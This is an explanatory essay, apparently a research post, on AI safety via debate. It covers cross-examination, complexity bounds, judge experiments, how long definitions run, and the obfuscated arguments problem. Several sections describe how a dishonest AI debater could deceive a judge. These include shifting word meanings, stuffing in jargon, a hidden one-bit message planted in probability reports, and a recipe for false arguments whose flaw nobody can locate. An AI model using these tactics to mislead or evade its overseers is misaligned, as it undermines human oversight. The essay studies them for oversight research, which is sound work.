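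The same method works on a word as plain as "between". Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. She counts three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, she has counted 5 twice, and if it excludes 5, the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7. A saved copy of Alice has to choose a meaning before she knows which part of her sum Bob will challenge.

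Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for copies. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the relevant round, where the opponent commits to an answer and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back indefinitely. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, though they published no success rate. They also worried about its effect on training. A dishonest Alice would have to be predictable to her own copies but not to Bob, even though Bob is a copy of the same model, and the team thought this game has no stable solution.

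An easier precaution is to tell each debater to keep to one line of argument. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this instruction because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into arguing the same position in different words. It keeps cooperative debaters' positions distinct, but a dishonest debater could ignore it.

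### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. Suppose Alice lies about the result of a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge could read. In an ordinary debate, she would describe the memory's contents at the start, middle and end, and the two debaters would keep halving the disputed part of the computation, as they did with the primes.

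This fails because any description short enough for the judge fits a huge number of exact memory states. After a couple of rounds, some of the states that fit Alice's description of the midpoint may agree with what came before and others with what comes after, but none with both. Bob knows there is an error but can't place it in either half, because Alice hasn't committed to one exact state.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice, saved at the start, for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if Alice had written out the whole computation in advance, and Bob can find the step where it goes wrong. The judge then reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice changes one of them to make the step look right, Bob asks the saved copies for the same bit and shows that the answers differ.

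This raises the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Both results assume that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that such results don't mean a person could verify the answer.

In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. MA contains roughly the claims with a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random numbers. Obfuscated arguments can also work when debaters are bounded, because Bob can't ask about a false step he hasn't found.

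### When a meaning can't be pinned down

Cross-examination worked in the iceberg example because one question settled the meaning and the judge could understand the answer. Barnes and colleagues thought ambiguity becomes fatal only when a concept can't be clarified in the space available. For concepts that take more than one question to clarify, they had only an informal argument that a liar must eventually say something specific to advance a case.

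A clarification may itself need clarifying. Suppose the copy of Alice explains displacement in terms of weight. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, and the two differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. A question and answer can take up to 400 characters, while an argument is limited to 250. If the judge had to read several such exchanges for each of several terms, the clarifications would soon be longer than the debate.

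Some concepts also don't divide into separate questions. Bob can ask about a computer's memory one bit at a time, and each bit is either 0 or 1. But if Alice calls a research plan "promising", no short list of yes-or-no questions determines what she means, and two answers that sound different may not contradict each other.

The judge also has to recognise a contradiction when Bob points one out. Two statements about adjoint functors might conflict without a layperson noticing. Familiar words therefore matter most in the passages Bob quotes to the judge and in the narrow claim that decides the debate. Elsewhere, it may be enough for terms to have a fixed meaning, as in the category theory example.

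### Jargon, length and other ways to sway a judge

If unfamiliar terms favour liars, adding jargon should help a false argument more than a true one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. Language models debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add professional-sounding jargon with no extra content, make them longer, include logical fallacies, or anchor the judge's view with an early piece of information. They altered the true side as often as the false side, which gave 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

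On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Jargon alone moved them by an estimated 7.2 points, compared with 7.1 for fallacies, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for extra length. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, so the ranking means little. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so unscreened jargon might have a smaller effect.

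These results only weakly support a vocabulary rule. Jargon may well sway judges, but the reported effect favours whichever side uses it, whether that side is right or wrong. Banning jargon would leave three other techniques that work in plain English and seem to be about as effective. The ban might even encourage one of them, because explaining a technical idea in familiar words usually takes longer.

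### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can also mislead by choosing among true statements. In the 2019 debates, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Bob can't win by disputing any single claim. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer that round's claims support, so that Bob can dispute the step from the claims to the answer.

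Even when the verdict is protected, a debater can still influence the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who defends the right answer but also has another purpose. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this with evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance. The debate isn't about maintenance, so Bob has no reason to dispute that suggestion if he only wants to win. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also come to believe that somebody was negligent, which no one has tested.

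Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a cross-examination protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In each round, Alice reports a probability, and Bob can challenge it if it looks wrong. Both work from samples, so the protocol must tolerate small errors. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden one-bit message by adding a small amount Δ to every report for one message and subtracting it for the other. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is a number of at least 150 set by the protocol, her chance of winning hardly changes. But over T rounds, the transcript's information about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it levels off.

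With d = 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem therefore shows that the loophole exists but has little bearing on debates of ordinary length. It is also about the information available in the transcript, not what a human judge would believe.

Holland and colleagues partly fix this problem by letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds as well as a single report. This catches steady shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 256 rounds catches a shift of 1/(16d). Catching a shift half that size takes a window four times as long, and the verifier has to do the extra checking. A vocabulary rule would make no difference here, because Alice's reports are plain numbers.

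### Judges who check and judges who don't

A clear objection helps only if the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic, arguing that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and solution in both conditions.

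The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
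|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking but not the two that checked less once a critic appeared. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In the two failed pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it's unclear how much poor checking or a poor critic contributed to the failures. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable benefit.

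Two cases show the difference it makes when a judge checks the critic's objection. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching network, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least five, so the program was wrong to treat a total of three as possible. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected a solution it had accepted without the critic. In the second, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, which wrongly stated that the code had a special case for zero, and accepted the solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, blame the judge for treating the critic's words as testimony instead of testing them against the code. The critic's objection was already short and easy to check, so a legibility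 rule would not have improved it.

In the June 2026 version of the same post, which adds mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. Elasky and colleagues are also more doubtful in this version about how the judges reached their verdicts. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it labelled solutions correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the gap. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably often just rubber-stamping the critic. The high checking rates in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

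Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, objected that the set-up was closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and never had to defend an answer it would otherwise have rejected. The judges therefore faced honest mistakes rather than deliberate changes to a word's meaning.

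## Whether new concepts can be spelled out in familiar terms, and at what length

A vocabulary rule would do little harm if debaters could restate everything they know in words the judge already knows. But some concepts may not break down into familiar parts, or may need far too many of them. Nobody knows whether people could in principle follow everything an AI system knows. The problem of length is better understood, because logicians have counted the symbols needed to write mathematical concepts out in full. The count can run to trillions even for the number 1.

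### Convincing someone from 1800 that you played Fortnite

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn proposed a thought experiment about the limits of debate. You travel back to 1800 and try to convince a random person that you played Fortnite, an online video game, earlier that day. An equally knowledgeable and clever opponent argues that you didn't. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet. Hobbhahn thought you would first have to establish that such things exist, and that some judges might never grasp them however well you explained.

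Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that the judge has much less to do than this. A full justification of your claim, starting only from what a person in 1800 knows or can easily check, would be a tree of arguments with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, but the judge only has to follow one path through it. Your opponent attacks the part of your case that looks weakest, you split that part into smaller claims to defend it, and your opponent attacks one of those. Eventually the dispute might come down to whether two balloons push each other apart after you rub them on hair, which the judge can try.

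The judge learns from such a debate only that a capable opponent looked for a flaw in the debater's explanation and couldn't find one. The judge still doesn't understand electricity or Fortnite.

Hobbhahn then asked about claims with several necessary parts. You have to show both that such a game could exist and that you played it, so an opponent who loses on one point might move to the other. Shah answered that the opponent gets only one attempt, and that a judge should rule against anyone who switches. An opponent who knows this will attack the weaker point, so the point left alone is probably the stronger one, though the judge couldn't explain why it is true.

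Hobbhahn dropped the objection about several parts and the claim that some concepts are in principle too hard for a judge. He still expected practical problems with questions that would take generations to explain, and he remained less sure than Shah that debates would always settle on the most rational answer.

One of his examples poses a problem for a rule that restricts debaters' vocabulary. Suppose our physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue in the familiar terms of the physics the judge already believes, and will sound more plausible from the start than the honest debater, who has to replace that physics. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward the dishonest side in this case. Hobbhahn later accepted that the honest debater could begin by pointing out cases the old physics gets wrong and then introduce the new theory gradually. That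 would help only if the judge listens for long enough and the rules allow the new theory's terms to be introduced.

### The universality threshold

Shah's reply assumes that the judge is above what researchers call a universality threshold, meaning that the judge could understand any concept given unlimited time and explanation. For example, the judge might spend a billion years on a single concept, going through each step by which an AI system arrived at it and working out what that step added. If the judge would understand the concept at the end, then there is probably a huge tree of small steps leading to it from what the judge knows now, and two debaters can argue down one path through that tree.

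Hobbhahn asked whether you could teach a dog quantum physics. Shah thought it might be possible in a billion years, if you taught the dog language and logic first. But he agreed that debate wouldn't work with today's dogs as judges, because they fall below the threshold of ability a judge needs. If humans fall below it too, AI systems could know things that no amount of explanation would make us understand.

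Irving and colleagues had reached a similar idea from their PSPACE result. They argued that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' capabilities limit debate, and that the question is whether people have reached it. Their main worry at that point was bias. A judge might reject a premise that both debaters accept, and since neither disputes it, the debate may never return to it. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, changing the instructions, or training people to judge. These measures might help with careless or prejudiced judges, but they can't supply a concept that every judge lacks, as a panel of people from 1800 would lack the concept of the internet.

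Experiments haven't shown how complex an argument can get before human judges can't follow it. Bowman ends his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, by asking what to do if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. He reports human debates about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges mostly couldn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, but they already had the concepts they needed to follow a story.

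Shah doesn't expect the gap between debaters and judges to become so large that explanation is hopeless, and would try to keep it small by using each generation of aligned systems to help oversee a slightly stronger one. A critic objected that people already fail to explain ideas to one another across much smaller gaps. Shah replied that human arguments are far shorter than the ones he has in mind, and usually aim to make the other person understand, which debate doesn't require. They therefore disagree partly about what a very long argument could achieve, and nobody has run one long enough to test this.

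### Concepts without an exact definition

The same critic offered a harder case than Fortnite. An inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You object that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of this idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor then plugs in a lamp, which lights up.

Shah would split your objection into claims: energy is never created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, and the box doesn't contain an endless supply. The inventor has to reject one of them. If it is the first, you describe how often physicists have tested it and what they found, and the dispute soon reaches something concrete. The critic replied that a finite number of experiments on particular machines can't rule out every machine unless the judge has an abstraction, such as energy, that covers them all. Without one, you would have to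 refute each design separately, and inventors can always produce more.

A debater banned from using the word "energy" could still say that no machine runs forever without fuel, but would lose the reason for applying that conclusion to a machine nobody has tested. The debater could cite the agreement of physicists instead, but this wouldn't work for a concept that an AI system has and no human expert does.

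Energy has an exact definition, but many everyday concepts don't. For these, as Irving and colleagues worried, the judge has no procedure to check. For example, an experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill. The doctor can explain this by mentioning colour, breathing and posture in words anyone understands, but another person who checked for the same signs would often reach a different verdict. A debate about those signs would then be about something slightly different from what the doctor noticed.

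This happens in the exact sciences too. Bowman describes a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Another specialist in the same subfield can answer them, but capable people from other sciences can't, even with web search and tens of minutes to work. The questions generally depend on both difficult concepts and tradecraft that specialists don't usually write down.

A debater could defend such a judgement indirectly, by showing how often similar judgements had turned out right. This defence can be made in familiar terms, but it requires a record of past cases whose outcomes people could check. There may be no such record for a new kind of question, which would leave the judge without either the debater's reasons or past results to go on.

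### What happens when you remove definitions

Even if a concept has an exact definition whose parts all eventually lead back to things the judge knows, length is still a problem because definitions build on other definitions.

Suppose a judge knows the word "parent", and a biologist who studies long lines of bacteria calls a parent's parent a level-1 ancestor. A level-2 ancestor is a level-1 ancestor of a level-1 ancestor, which is four generations back, and so on up to level 30. Each of the 30 definitions fits on one line and uses the previous term twice. Replacing every defined term with its definition turns the claim that X is a level-30 ancestor of Y into a chain in which the word "parent" occurs 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, times. Reading only those occurrences, at four words a second without a break, would take the judge about eight and a half years.

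A debate can settle the claim in 30 rounds by repeatedly halving it, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. Alice says that X is a level-30 ancestor of Y and must name the bacterium M halfway between them. She is then claiming that X is a level-29 ancestor of M and that M is a level-29 ancestor of Y. Bob challenges one of these claims, and they repeat the process until they are arguing about whether one bacterium is the parent of another, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues argue that many arguments that look irreducibly long can be rearranged this way, by stating what the first half establishes and then choosing which half to discuss.

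A strict vocabulary rule forbids the first move, because the judge doesn't know what a level-29 ancestor is. The debaters need short names for the branches they leave behind if they are to save time by following only one. A step rule allows the move, since the judge only has to see that each split matches the definition. A teach-first rule also works well here because the 30 definitions follow one pattern, which a person could learn in a minute or two. Thirty unrelated definitions would take much longer.

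The judge must also be able to tell which piece of the argument is under discussion. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about an average over a large data set. The debaters would divide the data repeatedly, and they would need a way to specify each subset in terms a human understands. If an AI system can describe the pieces only in its own concepts, dividing the argument doesn't bring the dispute any closer to concepts the judge understands.

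### How deep real definitions go

When mathematics is written out in primitive terms, its length grows at about the rate in the bacteria example. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this growth in MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems written in Lean. For each entry, they counted the symbols on the page and the primitive symbols left after expanding every reference to another entry. Entries that rested on more layers of definitions did not take up more space on the page, but their expanded length roughly doubled with each layer.

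The longest entry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms, too many for anyone ever to write out. A debate that halved what was left each round would reach a single term in about 346 rounds, which is long but possible.

The longest entry is about schemes, a basic kind of object in algebraic geometry. By coincidence, someone commenting on Hobbhahn's argument had picked schemes as an example of a concept that takes very long to explain to someone without the background. The commenter hoped that a debater could often avoid the explanation by telling the judge only that a particular scheme has a certain property, if the judge could understand the property without knowing what a scheme is. Programmers work this way when they use software through its interface without reading the code. This approach would relax the vocabulary rule so that the judge has to know only what follows from a term. The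 debaters could still dispute whether the scheme has the property, and they might then have to go back to the definition.

Human mathematics may also be unusually easy to shorten. Aksenov and colleagues argue that nested definitions compress it so well because people look for the parts of mathematics where this is possible. Their simplest model is ordinary counting. Writing 999,999 in tally marks takes 999,999 marks, but only 54 tokens if you have names for 10, 100 and the other powers of ten up to 100,000. This works because the order of the marks doesn't matter. For strings in which order does matter and the symbols obey no other rules, Aksenov and colleagues prove that some strings shorten by no more than a constant factor, even if the number of new names grows polynomially with the length of what they stand for.

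Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe starting with some true statements, joining every pair with "and", and repeating the process on the results. Each round doubles the length of the statements and roughly squares their number, so ten statements become about 10³² after five rounds, and nearly all of them are worthless.

An AI system could in principle discover a useful concept that has no short description in human terms, even with the help of definitions and lessons. But the system also has to store and use its concepts in limited memory, so the ones it relies on probably have some structure that a good teacher could exploit. People may still find that structure hard to grasp.

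### The number 1 in 4.5 trillion symbols

Nicolas Bourbaki was the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory. Their 1956 volume uses abbreviations to define the number 1 in a footnote, and Bourbaki suggested that the definition would take tens of thousands of symbols without the abbreviations. Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, showed that this estimate was too low by a factor of roughly a hundred million. The full expression has the number of symbols given in the title, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links between symbols to make it unambiguous. Mathias (1999) had worked out in an earlier abstract, *The ineffable name of 1*, that it would fill more than a million books of 1,000 pages each.

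The growth comes from the way Bourbaki expressed "there is". Their language has an operator, τ, that picks out an object with a given property R, if there is one. "There is an x with property R" then means that the object τ picks out has property R. To write this in full, you replace every x in R with a description of that object, which contains a copy of R. If R has L symbols and x occurs in it k times, the new formula has (k + 1) × L symbols.

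Repeating this soon makes formulas very long. Mathias takes a formula of 50 symbols in which x occurs twice and y five times. Adding "there is a y" makes it 6 × 50 = 300 symbols long, with 12 occurrences of x. Then adding "there is an x" makes it 13 × 300 = 3,900 symbols long. Adding them in the opposite order gives a formula with the same meaning but only 2,400 symbols.

Banning a single term can make an expansion far longer. The 1956 edition treated "ordered pair" as a basic notion with its own symbol, but the 1970 edition defined ordered pairs in terms of sets. This change lengthened the expansion of 1 from about 4.5 × 10¹² symbols to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴, or some 6 × 10⁴⁷ books. Solovay (1998) calculated the exact figures with a computer program and wrote to Mathias that the true total was much smaller than Mathias's estimate of 2 × 10⁷³. Since Bourbaki had guessed far too low and Mathias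 far too high, a developer probably couldn't tell from the definitions how much a vocabulary rule would lengthen an explanation.

This is the most extreme version of the vocabulary rule, because it bans every defined term. No sensible developer would impose it for a human judge, who already understands the number 1. The count matters for concepts that lie many definitions beyond what the judge knows, because debaters would have as much difficulty spelling them out as someone writing arithmetic in Bourbaki's primitives.

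The length of that definition doesn't show that the number 1 is hard to explain. Mathias gives another in the same language, in effect a set that has a member equal to every one of its members, which takes only 176 symbols and 56 links. For larger numbers, the lengths of definitions vary even more. By his rough calculations, for a large number n, one definition in Bourbaki's style has more than n to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹ symbols, while a standard one from set theory has about 2ⁿ and a cleverer one grows only as n². For n = 10, these formulas give a 1 followed by 2,048 zeros, about a thousand, and a hundred.

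The length of one explanation in familiar terms is only an upper limit on how long an explanation of the concept has to be. A debater restricted to familiar terms would have a strong incentive to look for a shorter one, and an AI system might be good at finding it. But in many cases nobody will know whether a shorter explanation exists.

### When the rules forbid a form of inference

A step rule can make arguments longer even if the vocabulary stays the same. The best-known example is by George Boolos, an American logician, who published it in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets it out. The argument is about the positive whole numbers, a function f and some property D, and it has five premises:

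1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. Most people see at once that this must be right. The number 1 has D, and whenever a number has D, the next one does too. Every whole number from 1 up therefore has D, including f(5, 5).

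It is also very large. The function f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below. That makes f(3, 4) equal to 65,536 and f(4, 4) a stack of 65,536 2s. The number f(5, 5) is larger still.

In first-order logic, the standard system, you can generalise about objects but not about sets of objects. Starting from Boolos's premises alone, you can't say that D holds for every whole number, because you can't define the whole numbers as those you reach from 1 by repeatedly adding 1. The obvious proof goes up one number at a time. Boolos estimated that any first-order proof would need at least f(4, 4) symbols.

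Second-order logic lets you generalise about sets too, and then the proof is short:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. Everything in N therefore has property D.
3. Call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Premises 1 and 2 show that 1 is good. Premises 1 and 3 show that if n is good, so is n + 1. The good numbers therefore form an inductive set, and everything in N is good.
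4. The number 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

Boolos's proof takes less than a page when written without abbreviations. Ketland later entered it into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. *Boolos Curious Inference* divides the formal version into fourteen lemmas, and the program verified each one quickly.

Debate can't make the first-order version manageable. Halving a proof of f(4, 4) symbols until one symbol is left takes log₂ f(4, 4) rounds. Taking the logarithm removes only one 2 from the stack, so the number of rounds would still be a stack of 65,535 2s. Following a single branch makes exponentially long arguments manageable, as in the PSPACE result, but the length of this proof grows far faster than exponentially.

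Ketland gives less extreme examples that debate could handle. In one, 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, so at least two share a house. The proof takes a few lines using numbers, sets and functions, but Ketland thinks the shortest first-order proof without them probably has more than 100 million symbols. A debate that halved the disputed section each round could narrow 100 million symbols to one in 27 rounds, though this would be a strange way to settle something that non-mathematicians find obvious.

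People easily accept Boolos's inference, which he took as strong evidence that first-order logic is a poor model of how they recognise valid arguments. A program could enforce a step rule that allows only a fixed list of elementary inferences, but such a rule could exclude arguments that the judge would follow easily. A step rule defined by what the judge can check would allow Boolos's short proof for a judge who understands induction, and a teach-first rule would allow it after a lesson.

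The more worrying possibility is that AI systems will have forms of reasoning that people lack, making human logic the weaker system. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that the gap between first-order and second-order logic recurs between each order of logic and the next. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements of arithmetic whose shortest proof at the lower order is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof at the higher order. For such statements, an AI system restricted to the judge's forms of inference would have a true answer and a short proof of it, but any argument it was allowed to make would be too long to finish.

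Gödel's result is about formal systems, and it doesn't show that anybody would ask about the statements it affects. An extra premise can also sometimes make up for a missing form of inference. Boolos's short proof, for example, also works in set theory if the judge accepts the axioms about sets. A debater might similarly ask a judge to accept a new principle instead of a new form of reasoning, but would then have to defend the principle.

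When no permitted argument is short enough, the best outcome is that a debater admits this and wins. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Go limited to 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to settle, then plays to delay the end. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong. Otherwise, she has shown that the limit is too short. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance wins every time. Under a legibility rule, the judge would have to decide whether the honest debater has run out of permitted arguments. An opponent with a short, familiar and false argument will insist that the question is easy.

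### Knowing which half is false

The 30-round debate about bacteria works only if Bob knows where Alice's error is. Suppose Alice's chain of a billion parents has a single false link. In every round, Bob must choose the half that contains it. If he picks the other half even once, everything Alice says from then on can be true, so the last claim passes the judge's check and Alice wins with a false answer.

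If Bob guesses, his chance of getting through all 30 rounds is 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. If he picks the right half 95% of the time and his mistakes are independent, he gets through about 21% of the time. At 99% accuracy he gets through 30 rounds about 74% of the time, but he would get through the 346 rounds needed for the longest MathLib entry only about 3% of the time. Short, familiar claims make the judge's last check easy, but they don't help Bob choose the right half.

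## When neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument

Alice can give a long argument in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which. Bob can know that her conclusion is false, but he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in the physics debates of 2019 and had no solution.

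A judge can't just believe Bob, because a dishonest debater can say the same thing about a correct argument. If Bob gives a long, correct argument that depends on every step, Alice can reply that one of the steps is probably wrong, though she can't say which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other says has a flaw. Checking a step will rarely help the judge distinguish the two cases, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is right too.

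Legibility rules don't exclude obfuscated arguments, since these can consist entirely of familiar words and checkable steps. The rules may even help a dishonest debater by forcing the honest one to give a long argument too.

### What experts lose in translation

An expert can justifiably be 90% confident in the answers to many questions. Barnes and Christiano think there are far fewer questions for which the expert could write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports this confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

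One reason is that the expert's concepts make the argument short. Suppose two skaters at rest push each other apart. A physicist who knows that momentum is conserved can say at once that the lighter skater moves off faster. Without that concept, the physicist would have to follow the forces on both skaters from moment to moment. The expert may also trust a concept because of experience, which can't be written out as a series of steps. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers imagines a debater who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. That feeling may be good evidence for the debater, but the judge can't check it.

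Translating an argument into plain steps can also make errors harder for the expert to find. A false argument doesn't have to be structured around the expert's concepts, so those concepts may not help the expert search it. According to Barnes and Christiano, debate is then in trouble if the true answer's only human-understandable arguments are too unwieldy for the model to find any error in them. It is also in trouble if the true answer has a human-understandable argument that the model could search reliably, but the model can't convince the judge that it could.

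In Barnes and Christiano's physics examples, two honest arguments had about 30 claims each, even though less than half of either was written out. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

### A number both debaters know is not prime

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, published as a challenge to find them. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob says it does, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works.

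A primality test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

Alice picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims look equally plausible. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If he could always tell, he could factor the number in about a thousand steps, because the smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴ and each correct choice halves the remaining range. Alice can say that Bob's proof must contain a mistake that she can't locate.

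Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that checking a primality proof is much easier than finding factors, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her in a way that his doesn't.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post from the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate, suggests how Bob could demonstrate this. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in various ranges. If the copy confidently answers no each time, Bob reveals the factors, which shows that Alice claims to know things she can't know. The method works only if Bob can invent questions that look like the disputed one and whose answers he knows, and the post describes cryptographic problems for which he can't. A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". One of the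 researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the judge knew that the two questions were similarly hard, and that the researchers had no good way to formalise that similarity.

### Building a false argument out of coin tosses

Factoring is a special case, but Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to argue for a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. For example, A could be the statement that the smallest prime factor of some huge number ends in 1 or 3 rather than 7 or 9. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F.

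Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, because F is false, but he can't tell which. Alice now picks two more statements of the same kind, B and C, and replaces her two claims with four:

1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together give A, and claims 3 and 4 give "A implies F", so F follows from the four. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Working through the cases shows that exactly one of the four claims is always false:

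| A | B or C | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B true | 1 |
| False | B false | 2 |
| True | C true | 3 |
| True | C false | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent, the four cases are equally likely, so each claim has a 75% chance of being true. Alice can split every claim again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checked 20 at random would find the false one about 2% of the time.

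Claims like number 2 would look odd in an ordinary debate, so the everyday version of the recipe asks for a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should be likely to be true if Alice's answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. It should also be substantial enough to support her answer if everyone assumes it. After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever she wants.

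As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later wrote, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

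### From PSPACE to MA

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always challenge the false half because he could count the primes in it. The PSPACE result makes this possible in general by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real systems to have that, but the hope was that they would have clever ways of representing a problem and could unpack the disputed part for the judge without working through an exponentially long argument in human terms.

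Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater can do only polynomial-time computation, people can trust essentially only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited power who may lie, and Arthur is a king with limited time and a coin to toss. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a polynomial-time procedure for checking proofs, which may use coin tosses, such that:

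- when the answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length convinces him with probability at least 2/3;
- when the answer is no, no proof convinces him with probability above 1/3.

In MA, Merlin sends one proof and there is no debate, so it is much like NP except that the checker can use randomness. The important difference from debate is that someone has to write down the whole proof, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

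### Writing out the whole case first

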